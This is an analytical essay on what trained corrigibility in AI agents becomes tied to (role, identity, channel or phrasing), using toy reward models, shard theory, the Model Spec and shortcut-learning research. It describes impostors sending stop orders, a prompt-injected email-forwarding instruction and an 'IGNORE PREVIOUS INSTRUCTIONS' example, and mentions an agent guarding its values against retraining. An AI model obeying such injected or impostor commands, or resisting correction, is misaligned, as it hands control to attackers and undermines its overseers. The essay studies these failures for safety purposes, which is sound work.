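# Whether trained deference attaches to the corrector's role or to surface cues

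## What happens in a correction event and what deference could be tied to

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it. A corrigible system stops or changes course when they ask, and it lets them alter its goals or code. Developers try to train this disposition by rewarding a system when it accepts correction. Corrigibility matters for safety because a system that resists correction may keep a fault its developers could otherwise repair. But if the system accepts correction from anybody, anyone who can type to it can take control.

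When an agent earns a reward for accepting a correction, a particular person is speaking, that person has the authority to give the order, and the message arrives by a certain route and sounds confident. Later the agent will meet situations in which only some of these hold, and its behavior will depend on what its learned tendency to defer became tied to. That could be the person or office of the corrector, the sound of the message, something the agent had already learned and was thinking when the reward came, or the grading process itself.

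### One correction event

Suppose a freight company runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and work through a task over many steps. The agent is halfway through rewriting the delivery schedule when Helen Pike, the operator in charge, opens the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company controls and customers normally never see. She writes, "Stop the current task. Do not resume without authorisation." The agent stops, reports which files it has changed, and waits. A grader scores the episode well, and the training algorithm rewards the agent.

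This is a *correction event*, an episode in which someone tells an agent to stop, change course or accept modification, and the agent accepts or resists. Five things were true when the reward came. The writer's *identity*, meaning the particular person or organisation regardless of office, was Helen Pike. Her *role*, meaning the position that carries authority to correct the agent regardless of who holds it, was operator. The *channel*, the route by which a message reaches the agent, was the system prompt, though it could have been a customer's message or a tool's output. The phrasing was the company's standard stop order, and the tone was flat and certain. Phrasing and tone are *surface cues*, properties of a message that usually accompany authority but do not confer it.

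Suppose many such rewards leave the agent with a *deference value*, a learned tendency that steers its choices toward accepting correction. An agent that had only memorised a reply to Pike's exact sentence would not have one. The *attachment* of a deference value is the feature or features of a situation that activate it.

Nobody can read the attachment off Pike's episode, and a small model makes the reason plain. Give each of the five features a value f of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and give each a weight w, starting at zero. Let the agent comply with probability

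p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

After a rewarded act of compliance, a standard reinforcement rule with learning rate α adds α(1 − p)f to each weight. In Pike's episode every f equals 1, so every weight rises by the same amount, and after a thousand such episodes the five weights are still equal. Behaviour in these episodes depends only on the sum of the weights, so an agent with all its weight on role would act the same and earn the same reward as one with all its weight on tone.

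### Four cases that pull the features apart

To separate the features, we need situations in which some of them are missing. In each of the four situations below, the message arrives in the system prompt, and the agent can check its signature against a current staff register.

- **Case A.** Pike, still the operator, writes in unusual and hesitant words: "Hm, sorry, maybe leave the schedule thing for now?"
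- **Case B.** An impostor with a stolen login sends the usual stop order in the usual tone.
- **Case C.** Pike has moved to another department. Her successor, who now holds the role, sends the usual order.
- **Case D.** Pike, having handed over the role, sends the usual order through a login that nobody cancelled.

| Deference attached to | A: authorised, hesitant words | B: impostor, usual words | C: successor | D: former holder |
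|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Defers | Does not defer | Does not defer | Defers |
| Role | Defers | Does not defer | Defers | Does not defer |
| Channel | Defers | Defers | Defers | Defers |
| Surface cues | Does not defer | Defers | Defers | Defers |

No two rows are the same, but a tester can distinguish two rows only by including a column where they differ. Identity and role give the same answers in A and B and differ only when someone new takes over the role, so an experiment with impostors but no successors cannot distinguish them. The channel also has to stay the same across cases. If the impostor could write only in a customer's message, an agent that defers to the channel would ignore him just as an agent that defers to the role would, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the first agent understands authority.

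An agent whose deference is attached to role defers in cases A and C but not in B and D. Case A has three features present (identity, role and channel), and case B also has three (channel, phrasing and tone). C and D have four each. With the equal weights that Pike's episode produced, no threshold on the total can therefore separate A from B or C from D.

The remedy is a *contrast episode*, a training episode that separates two features which usually occur together. Suppose the developer adds episodes like case D and rewards the agent for declining. Each update lowers the weights on identity, channel, phrasing and tone, but leaves the role weight unchanged because role is absent. Once those four weights are below zero and the role weight is large enough to outweigh them in Pike's original episode, the agent gives the role pattern in all four cases. A real network is much less tidy. All five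 features have the same predictivity in Pike's episode, since each agrees perfectly with the rewarded response, but they may differ in availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use them. If the network relies on confident tone, it has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that works on the training data but fails when it no longer coincides with the intended one.

The test includes a staff register because role is a fact about how the company is organized, and the network receives only text. Attachment to role can therefore only mean attachment to the network's own estimate of who holds the role. Without the register and the signature, case B would look exactly like a genuine order. An agent attached to role would then defer too, so we couldn't use the test to tell what its deference is attached to.

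The harm from obeying an impostor depends on what he orders. An agent that stops on his order loses some work, but one that changes course or lets him modify it may go on to serve him.

### How training could produce an attachment

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts the next word or word fragment from the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights on a vast body of text until the predictions are good. That text includes managers, officials who have resigned, forged letters and many brisk memos. By the time developers reward the model for deferring, it has very likely formed separate representations of authority and of how authority sounds.

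Reinforcement comes after the model responds. A person or a program scores the response, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make well-scored responses more likely in similar circumstances. The score is a single number, with no record of which feature of the situation earned it. *Credit assignment* is how a learning rule determines which internal computations a reward strengthens. In a neural network, it usually relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability of the response. A feature that the network registered but did not use gets little or no direct credit.

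In shard theory, the research programme behind Alex Turner's account of how values form, this process produces shards. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations in a neural network that a context activates and that steer behaviour; a reward makes the active ones more likely to activate again in similar contexts. A deference value would be a shard, and it would be attached to the context that activates it.

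The overview essay *Shard Theory* illustrates the process with a baby and a lollipop. The baby flails, sugar reaches its tongue, and the brain's reward circuitry strengthens whatever computations ran in the preceding half-minute or so. One of these might be a simple routine for reaching towards red discs in the middle of the visual field. After enough lollipops, every proxy that the baby can represent and that slightly increases reward gains some influence over behaviour. Random twitches also occurred, but they do not reliably lead to sugar, so they fade or survive as tics.

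Applied to Pike's order, this suggests that deference would attach partly to each of her name, her office, the system prompt and her manner. A shard can respond only to something the network has a detector for, so deference cannot attach to role in a network that does not represent role. The analogy is limited, however, because the essay's half-minute rule is a guess about a crude mechanism in the brain, and a gradient assigns credit more finely than that mechanism does. The essay also concedes that its attempt at a theory is "probably not going to pan out".

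A chat model receives the whole conversation as one run of text, in which the application inserts markers called *role tags* to label each stretch as system, user, assistant or tool. These tags mark the channel each message came through. Despite the name, a role tag is evidence of the sender's role, in the sense of authority, only to the extent that the right people control the right channels.

Researchers can also look for these features inside the network. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that can be treated as a point h in a space. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on such points, for instance to separate messages by authorised writers from messages by unauthorised ones. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the information is present in h, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers look for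 a *direction*, a line in that space that tracks the concept. They often find one by subtracting the average h for unauthorised messages from the average h for authorised ones. They then add the resulting vector to h, or remove the part of h that lies along it, and see whether deference rises or falls.

The earlier confound can recur here. If every authorised message in the sample is also confident, the probe may be detecting confidence rather than role. Researchers who want a probe for role have to train or test it on messages like those in cases A to D.

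### What developers say deference should track

The freight company would presumably want the role row of the table. Published rules for commercial models aim for something close to it and rely heavily on channel. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules rank highest and come only from the rulebook and its detailed policies. System instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers (the customers who build applications on the models), instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone is enough to override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. Only OpenAI can issue system instructions, so Pike's order would be sent as a developer message.

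For developers and users, authority in this scheme depends on role. A developer's instruction carries the same authority whichever developer wrote it. At the system level, identity matters too, because only one named organisation may issue system instructions. Authority to correct also depends on what needs correcting. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

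The model learns the rank of a message from its role tag, which the application sets and the model cannot. The messages sent with the stolen login in case B and the uncancelled one in case D both carry the developer tag, so under the default rule both start out with developer authority, as in the channel row. In effect, OpenAI relies on passwords and access controls outside the model to ensure that whoever uses the developer channel holds the developer role.

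The rulebook calls for judgement when a message's role and its actual source clearly differ. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward any matches to a stranger. Although the line is inside a user message, the model should ask the user about it and send nothing. Whenever the source of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. OpenAI also rules out deference based on phrasing alone. The model should refuse a customer who types "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and demands a car for a dollar, and even a system message that announces a "safety testing mode" cannot override a root rule.

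Case C is harder to settle from the text, because the drafters were probably not thinking about staff turnover. When an agent works within an agreed scope, only "the original user or developer" may widen or change it. Read strictly, that phrase favours identity, and Pike's successor could not extend a job that Pike had set up. If "developer" means the company, the successor speaks for the same party and could extend the job.

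The 2025 text forbids the model from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as a goal, and requires any sub-agents it employs to respect stop-work requests. OpenAI added a section on human oversight in the version of 29 October 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, it says the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not bypass monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The document states what OpenAI intends, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's own admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, so it is poor evidence of what their deference attaches to.

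*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), co-written by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes models whose single overriding goal is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would accept shutdown, modification or new goals from its principal without resistance and treat everyone else as the principal has instructed, whereas OpenAI spreads authority over several ranks and has the model refuse some orders from every rank. The proposal does allow for technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Potham and Harms argue for a single goal on the grounds that human values are tacit and changeable, so developers who try to write them into a model will get some of them wrong, and a model that protects its goals will then protect the errors.

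The principal could be a particular person or whoever holds an office, and the paper does not choose between the two. Its proposals for certifying principals suggest an office with entry requirements. Potham and Harms list several places where a model might keep its understanding of its principal, including its weights, a prompt, the running conversation and an external memory. If the weights encode Pike as the principal, the model will keep deferring to her and turning her successor away after she leaves, until someone retrains it. If a prompt names the principal, the handover takes one edit, but anyone who can edit the prompt can name themselves. Potham and Harms plan to compare these methods for how easily they update and how well they withstand manipulation, which are roughly the demands of case C and case B, respectively.

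Potham and Harms's training material is less useful. The appendix opens with short stories, each with a verdict on whether the agent behaved corrigibly, and whenever someone gives the agent an order, the story calls that person "the principal". An agent trained on such stories would get plenty of practice deferring without ever having to work out who the principal is. Potham and Harms include "authority ambiguity" among the adversarial tests they want to run, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no results.

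## The case that deference attaches to the corrector's role or identity

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Alex Turner, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that reward can tie a value to the thing its designers had in mind. It presents a thought experiment in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that goes on to make a great many diamonds. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values but still test whether designers can aim an agent at something. He expected many of the story's details to be wrong. The story does not deal with deference, so applying it to an authorised corrector extends his example, and a corrector differs from a diamond in ways that weaken the argument.

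### What reward does to an agent

The story rests on a claim Turner defended separately in 2022, that reward is not the optimization target. In the training methods he considered, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded act but does not give the agent a goal. When an agent earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, its computations at the time are about rubbish and bins, so training will mostly build up routines for recognising and moving rubbish. The agent would come to want the reward itself only if computations about reward were guiding its actions when it was rewarded.

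One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it must select for agents that want reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The reply also counts against any confident prediction about what deference attaches to, because Helen Pike's role and her flat tone accompanied the reward equally.

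If Turner is right, an agent can acquire a value about correctors rather than scores. The claim is weaker for language models than he first thought. He always expected agents to place some secondary value on reward. In 2025 he added that he had not understood how pretraining could give a model thoughts about reward before reinforcement began, and that training on human ratings may well strengthen those thoughts.

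### From diamonds to authorised correctors

Turner imagines training a network in three stages. The network first learns to predict a large body of data that includes more about diamonds than usual. It then imitates human demonstrators, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for approaching diamonds.

By the last stage the network should already have a concept of diamond, because predicting its data and making sense of the demonstrators required one. Turner relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners settle on much the same concepts. One commenter thought he was "vastly overestimating" how natural the diamond concept is. A language model very likely has a general concept of authority by this stage, but it may have no concept of the person entitled to correct that particular model. That concept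 describes a relation between one agent and one office, which a company defines by its own rules and can change quickly.

Turner then argues that the easiest change reward can make to such a network is to add a simple rule over concepts it already has, roughly "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it". Each update combines many episodes, some in which the agent approached the diamond and some in which it did not, and mostly strengthens the active features that distinguish the two groups. He would put a label reading "diamond" under the stone so that the concept is strongly active when the reward comes. The equivalent rule for deference is "IF an authorised corrector speaks, THEN comply".

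The analogy is weakest at this step. Seeing a diamond activates the diamond concept directly, whereas the freight agent has to infer authority by comparing a signature with the staff register. If the agent complies without drawing that inference, the role concept doesn't contribute to the decision and receives little credit. The rule "IF a stop order appears in the system prompt, THEN comply" needs no inference at all. A label reading "authorised" would make the role concept more active, but the agent could then learn a rule based on the label instead.

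A model may not act on a message's rank even when an application marks it explicitly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of contradictory formatting instructions, such as a system message demanding at least ten sentences and a user message demanding fewer than five. With only one instruction to follow, the models obeyed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system message an average of 10 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models also strongly favored some instructions over others, whichever message contained them. Newer models have since surpassed all six, and conflicting sentence counts are very different from an order to shut down, but the result is a reason not to assume that models will reliably act on marked authority.

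Impostors also adapt to the test an agent uses for authority, unlike sapphires, which do not adapt to its test for diamonds. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document about how its AI model Claude should behave, considers a user who claims to be a nurse. People learn which claims get them the answers they want and tell others, so in the long run a model can trust the claim only if it comes with signals that are hard to fake. The commentary also raises the concern that someone could easily impersonate an Anthropic developer.

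Turner knew that several rules might form at once, including "go to gems" and "go to shiny objects". To weaken them, he would add contrast episodes that penalise the agent for approaching objects resembling a diamond in one respect. Most of his scenes have a natural counterpart in correction training.

| Turner's scene | Approaching earns | Counterpart for the freight agent | Complying earns |
|---|---|---|---|
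| A diamond | Reward | The current operator orders a stop | Reward |
| A sapphire | Penalty | A manager with no authority over the agent orders a stop | Penalty |
| A white shiny object | Penalty | An impostor sends the standard order in the standard tone | Penalty |
| A small object | Penalty | A customer sends an order as short as Pike's | Penalty |
| Five chairs | Penalty | A delivery note happens to contain the word "stop" | Penalty |

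Turner also suggests inspecting which features a diamond activates, then adjusting the scenes until only the diamond feature separates approach from avoidance. He wants the episodes to come early, before the agent knows about its training and could behave well just to keep its existing values. A language model that has read about AI training may be past that point before its first correction event. The list also includes nothing like a handover, which doesn't matter for diamonds but does for deference, because an operator can lose that role.

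### What keeps the concept in place

The last premise is that the learned concept persists. Turner argues that once a rule based on the diamond concept reliably earns reward, later rewards keep strengthening it. Stranger concepts that might have replaced it get little reinforcement, because the diamond concept already produces the rewarded behaviour. He calls this "job security", and it resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned one cue learns little about a second cue added later. The same mechanism would protect tone if tone earned the early rewards, because it favours whichever concept is learned first.

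Whether deference attaches to the corrector's role also depends on how often the agent uses the concept of that role. Turner's agent finds a diamond at the end of every task, including the chess games and the mazes, so every reward strengthens the diamond value. Corrections are much rarer, and most of the freight agent's rewards would come from finishing schedules that nobody interrupted.

Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, doubted that reward is what keeps the concept in the network. In his view the diamond concept stays because it is useful for predicting the world. He was more worried about the value built on it, and wrote down a simple version of shard theory to show why:

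f(o) = softmax(Σᵢ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o))

Here o is what the agent observes and f(o) is the resulting set of probabilities over actions. Each shard i has a set of preferences fᵢ(o) over the possible actions and an activation aᵢ(o), perhaps between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the situation activates the shard. The softmax function turns the sum of these preferences, weighted by activation, into probabilities. When a new task arrives, training can either extend the diamond shard to handle it or lower that shard's activation in that setting and let a different shard take over. If other shards take over often enough, the diamond shard may lose all its influence, even though the network still represents what a diamond is.

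Turner did not find that mechanism plausible, though he allowed that the shard might lose influence in other ways. He called the question quantitative and said that people who take up an enjoyable new activity do not usually lose their other important values. Neither had measurements. Lang's distinction between the concept and the value is still useful for deference. A model that goes on predicting text will probably keep its concept of authority without reward, but its tendency to act on that concept could fade as it practises long stretches of uninterrupted work. A developer who took Lang's worry seriously would therefore keep correction episodes in training until the end.

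Only part of Turner's remaining support for the diamond value applies to deference. He expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to protect its diamond value from further training, since losing it would mean fewer diamonds. But an agent that protected its deference value in the same way would be resisting a form of correction.

### One corrector leaves the person tied to the office

Suppose the freight company follows Turner's advice and trains with many impostors and many hesitant messages from Pike, but Pike remains the operator throughout. Pike's identity and the operator role are then both present or both absent in every episode, so in the small model with one weight per feature, the two weights stay equal however long training runs.

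Suppose training leaves a weight of 3 on identity, 3 on role, −1 on channel and −0.5 each on phrasing and tone. The agent correctly obeys Pike's hesitant message in case A with probability σ(5), over 99 percent, and obeys the impostor in case B with probability σ(−2), only about 12 percent. But the weights total 1 for both the successor in case C and the former operator in case D, so the agent obeys each of them 73 percent of the time. More impostor episodes would not help it tell these two apart, because the impostor has neither the identity nor the role.

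Handovers would help only if training includes both case C and case D. If the developer adds only case C and rewards the agent for obeying the successor, the weights on role, channel, phrasing and tone all rise. Pike's old login still triggers the weights on identity, channel, phrasing and tone, so the agent becomes more likely to obey her after she has left. If the developer adds only case D, the weights on channel, phrasing and tone fall along with the identity weight, and the agent starts refusing to obey the successor.

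With equal numbers of cases C and D, the changes to the weights they share cancel at first. Let p be the 73 percent chance of obeying, and suppose the agent gets a reward only when it responds correctly. In case C it obeys with probability p, and the rule then adds α(1 − p) to each active weight. In case D it declines with probability 1 − p, and the rule then subtracts αp from each active weight. The average change is αp(1 − p) in each case, upwards in C and downwards in D. Channel, phrasing and tone are active in both cases, so their weights stay the same on average. The role weight rises by about 0.2α and the identity weight falls by the same amount, and repeating the pair widens the gap between them.

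A company's ordinary records would contain many examples of case C, because every genuine correction after a handover comes from the successor, but few of case D, because former operators seldom try to give orders. Training on the records alone would therefore tend to produce the first fault. The successor's name also becomes a new confound, since a network could learn to obey Pike and then one more person, rather than whoever holds the office. Training needs many office-holders, each shown both in and out of office, and a visible register that identifies the current one.

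The best available figures on how many such episodes are enough come from simulated agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid-world environments where a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lies, nearly always earned the same reward as the intended goal. They varied the share of training levels that separated the two goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When training levels were drawn at random, agents in two of the environments kept pursuing the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of levels separated the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough. An earlier experiment by other researchers, in the game CoinRun, succeeded with 2 percent.

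Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that rare separating levels can fail to rule out the proxy goal. If the total reward available in a level is scaled to between 0 and 1, and α now stands for the share of levels that separate the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average may therefore settle on the proxy agent when α is no larger than ε. If one correction episode in a thousand involves a handover, an agent attached to Pike personally loses at most 0.001 in average reward on this scale.

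Developers can do better than random sampling. The same team tested an adversary that chooses the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1 percent of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which was given each level's exact best achievable score, worked at every nonzero share they tried. For deference, this would mean searching for handovers the agent gets wrong and training on more of them. The percentages may not carry over, because these networks learned from scratch, and a language model that already has a concept of succession could need fewer examples. The method assumes that rewards in the separating episodes are correct, so whoever grades a handover must know who holds the role.

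Without handovers in training, reward doesn't determine whether the network defers to the person or to the office, so it learns whichever is easier. Pike's name is a fixed string that a network can easily detect, but pretraining hasn't linked her name to obedience, whereas it contains countless examples of people obeying whoever runs the operation. The balance may differ for system instructions to OpenAI's models, because one famous organisation has held that role throughout training and its name already has many associations. Unless developers write episodes in which that authority passes to someone else, nobody can tell from the training data whether the model defers to the company or to its office.

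### Related goals and the impostor

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2022 that rewarding an agent around diamonds would leave it with a collection of related subgoals. It might care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why these would replace the diamond value rather than form alongside it. He agreed that failing to get the right value was one of the main ways his plan could go wrong, but thought relatively simple interventions would plausibly prevent it. He had never asked for an agent that cared only about diamonds, since one that also likes games and glitter will still make a lot of them.

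That reply works for diamonds because an extra value does little harm as long as the intended one is strong. With deference, extra values cause harm even when the intended one is strong. In Lang's formula, a shard attached to role has an activation near zero when an impostor writes, so it adds almost nothing to the sum and does not count against compliance. Any shards attached to the system prompt, the standard phrasing and the flat tone remain active, and they all count towards compliance.

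If the five weights are equal and the agent obeys Pike's original order 99 percent of the time, each weight is about 0.92. The three features present in case B then add up to 2.76, and the agent obeys the impostor 94 percent of the time, even though its deference value is partly attached to the corrector's role. The agent needs the negative weights that contrast episodes produce to refuse him reliably. Soares's worry is therefore more serious for deference than for diamonds, and having a role-based value in addition to the others offers little reassurance.

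Commenters on Turner's essay debated a similar point. One critic argued that errors in the trainers' labels would pull the agent towards the labelling process. A defender of Turner expected training to produce an ensemble of shards, each with a slightly different version of "diamond". The critic replied that a mix of shards need not produce a mix of behaviour, because shards that favour the same action and together hold enough weight control what the agent does. In case B, the shards tied to channel, phrasing and tone would be such a group.

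The closest experiment suggests a less uniform outcome. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner earned much the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two diverged, always predicting that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the length of the path.

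Mini and colleagues also found eleven sets of activations, about halfway through the network, that tracked where the cheese was. Raising a single activation in one of these sets often sent the network somewhere else. The network therefore represented the intended goal, and that representation influenced its behaviour, but it still ignored the cheese in some mazes. Similarly, even if researchers found a direction for role that changed the freight agent's behaviour, role might not determine what the agent does.

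This network is tiny and has no language, and the comparison with case B is loose. The cheese and the corner draw the network in different directions, whereas every familiar feature of the impostor's message favours obeying him, and only what the agent learned from earlier refusals favours refusing. If the result does carry over, an agent with several attachments and some contrast training would obey some impostors and refuse others, depending on details such as how closely the wording matched the standard order and how near the failed signature was to it. A tester who saw the agent refuse one impostor could therefore not assume that it would refuse the next.

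## The case that deference attaches to surface cues

The freight agent needs several steps to check a signature against the staff register, but a few familiar words can make a message sound like a stop order. The argument for surface cues is that if the message in every rewarded episode both sounds like a stop order and comes from someone with the authority to issue one, training will mostly strengthen the agent's response to how the message sounds.

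This argument comes from research on shortcuts, most of it in image and text classifiers and none of it about correction events. By 2020 researchers had collected many examples. Image classifiers often identified objects by texture, while people go by shape, so a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that might lead a network to rely on it, predictivity and availability. If the feature z can be positive or negative and the correct label y is +1 or −1, predictivity is the probability that z and y have the same sign, which can be calculated from the training data alone. Availability is how easily the network can extract and use the feature, so it also depends on the network.

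To vary predictiveness and availability independently, the team built artificial data with a core feature that matched the label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. They then compared the trained networks' decisions on 900 combinations of feature values with those of a statistically optimal classifier. A shortcut that carries some information deserves some weight, so only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's counts as a bias. When the two features were equally predictive, deep networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive.

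The team found the same pattern in photographs. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures of cut-out birds placed on separate backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time, and the team varied how often the background did. They then tested the network on congruent images, in which the bird and background supported the same answer, such as a water bird over water, and incongruent images, in which they supported opposite answers, such as a water bird in a forest.

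As the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy rose on congruent images and fell steeply on incongruent ones. An optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less, so predictivity could not explain the network's errors, and the team concluded that the background was more available than the bird. In support of this, the network classified more of the incongruent images correctly when the team enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

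Case B, in which an impostor sends the usual stop order, resembles an incongruent image because the phrasing favours obeying while the sender's lack of the required role favours refusing. The freight company is in a worse position than the bird team. In Pike's episodes, phrasing is as predictive as role, so even an optimal classifier would have no reason to choose role over phrasing. Testing only with genuine orders in the standard wording is like testing only on congruent images, since phrasing and role always agree.

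The comparison is imperfect because a background fills most of a photograph, while a signature may take up as much text as the order above it. The bird experiment therefore doesn't show whether phrasing is more available than role to a language model, although researchers have since found shortcuts in models trained to tell message roles apart.

### How phrasing can take most of the credit

Adding availability to the small model of Pike's episode shows what a difference in it would do. If feature i has weight wᵢ and availability aᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise, the agent's score for accepting a correction is

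s = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢxᵢ,

and it accepts with probability p = σ(s), where σ is the same logistic function as before. After each episode, training changes the weights by

Δwᵢ = η(y − p)aᵢxᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and y is 1 if the right response was to accept and 0 if it was to refuse. The feature's influence is aᵢwᵢ, the amount it adds to the score when present. Availability enters once through the update and again through the influence, so each update changes the influence of a feature that is present by η(y − p)aᵢ². Influence therefore grows with the square of availability.

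Suppose, using invented numbers, that role has an availability of 1 and phrasing an availability of 3. Because both features are present in every episode and both weights start at zero, phrasing gains nine times as much influence as role. Training continues until the score for an ordinary order reaches 4, with 0.4 from role and 3.6 from phrasing, and the agent accepts 98 percent of such orders. In case A, where Pike has the authority but writes hesitantly, the score is 0.4 and the agent accepts 60 percent of the time, only slightly above the 50 percent before training. In case B, the score is 3.6 and the agent obeys the impostor 97 percent of the time.

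The developer then adds contrast episodes that train the agent to refuse in case B and accept in case A. The first case B update cuts phrasing's influence by η × 0.973 × 9, or about 8.8η. The first case A update raises role's influence by η × 0.401 × 1, or about 0.4η. Because each update scales with squared availability, phrasing's influence is quick to remove, just as it was quick to build up.

Suppose each further round of training sums the updates from one ordinary order, one case A and one case B, with a learning rate of 0.1.

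| Stage | Role's influence | Phrasing's influence | Accepts ordinary order | Accepts case A | Accepts case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After ordinary orders only | 0.4 | 3.6 | 98% | 60% | 97% |
| After 7 rounds with contrast episodes | 0.77 | −0.14 | 65% | 68% | 46% |
| After roughly 1,000 rounds | 8 | −4 | 98% | Over 99% | 2% |

By the last row, the corrector's role largely determines whether the agent accepts the correction. With the usual phrasing, adding the role raises the agent's acceptance rate from 2 percent to 98 percent.

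Let R be role's influence and P be phrasing's. Ordinary orders push P up in proportion to 1 − σ(R + P), and case B pushes it down in proportion to σ(P). The two pushes balance when P = −R/2, which explains the ratio between the last two influences. P settles near −R/2 while R keeps growing.

The third row shows the risk of stopping retraining early. After seven rounds, the agent refuses the impostor slightly more often than not, but it now also ignores about one in three genuine stop orders, because phrasing has lost influence that role has not yet replaced. Restoring 98 percent compliance takes roughly 1,000 rounds, whereas the original training needed fewer than 60 episodes.

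These figures assume that the developer shows the agent the right response. If the agent learns only from rewards for its own choices, it can't be rewarded for refusing the impostor until it does so, which at first happens about once in 38 attempts. Penalising it for obeying helps only a little, because each penalty of the same size as the reward reduces the influence of phrasing by about 0.24η. Training would start much faster with demonstrated refusals.

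The company can also create its own contrast episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that an adversary that edits training levels could prevent agents from learning a proxy goal, provided its edits could create levels that separated the proxy goal from the intended one. This held even when none of the original levels separated the two. The company would do the equivalent by replacing the signature on a genuine stop order.

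### What the linear model leaves out

Despite an apparent contradiction, the example is compatible with the results of Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models show little shortcut bias and proved that an idealised linear network has none. In their experiments, the core and shortcut features sometimes disagreed, so one division of influence fitted best, and an amplified feature just needed a smaller weight. The features never disagree in Pike's episodes, so every division that adds up to 4 fits equally well, and the choice among them depends on which weight grows fastest from zero. Once the contrast episodes arrive, the example agrees with their finding, because phrasing settles near −R/2 whatever the availabilities are. Their theorem concerns predictions on data like the training data. The example shows no bias there either, because the agent accepts 98 percent of ordinary orders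 however the influence is divided.

Hermann and colleagues found that deep nonlinear networks were biased toward more available features even when the training data contained disagreements between features, and that the bias grew with depth. For an idealised network with one nonlinear layer, they proved that the output is always more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features. A large enough advantage in availability can also outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity. Language models are deep and nonlinear too, so contrast episodes may be less effective in a real agent than in the table, and some reliance on phrasing could remain.

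The proportions of the training data matter too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses shortcuts that arise because most training examples share them. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. A step on "Stop the current task" would probably change the response to a similarly worded order more than the response to "maybe leave the schedule thing for now?"

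The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of response across all the inputs, and the network learns each pattern independently of the others. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. After training for a time t, the error in that pattern is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value. Lim, Kim and Moon showed that in a linear network, the patterns belonging to large clusters of similar examples have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. In a small nonlinear network trained on the bird pictures, the patterns with large eigenvalues responded mainly to the background.

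Learning first would matter little if the slower patterns eventually caught up. According to Lim and colleagues, they often don't. When the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on cluster k has magnitude

πₖmₖ / (v + πₖmₖ²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and v = 0.1. A cluster with 95 percent of the examples gets a weight of 0.90, and one with 5 percent gets 0.33. If v falls to 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, so the imbalance nearly disappears when the examples within each cluster are almost identical.

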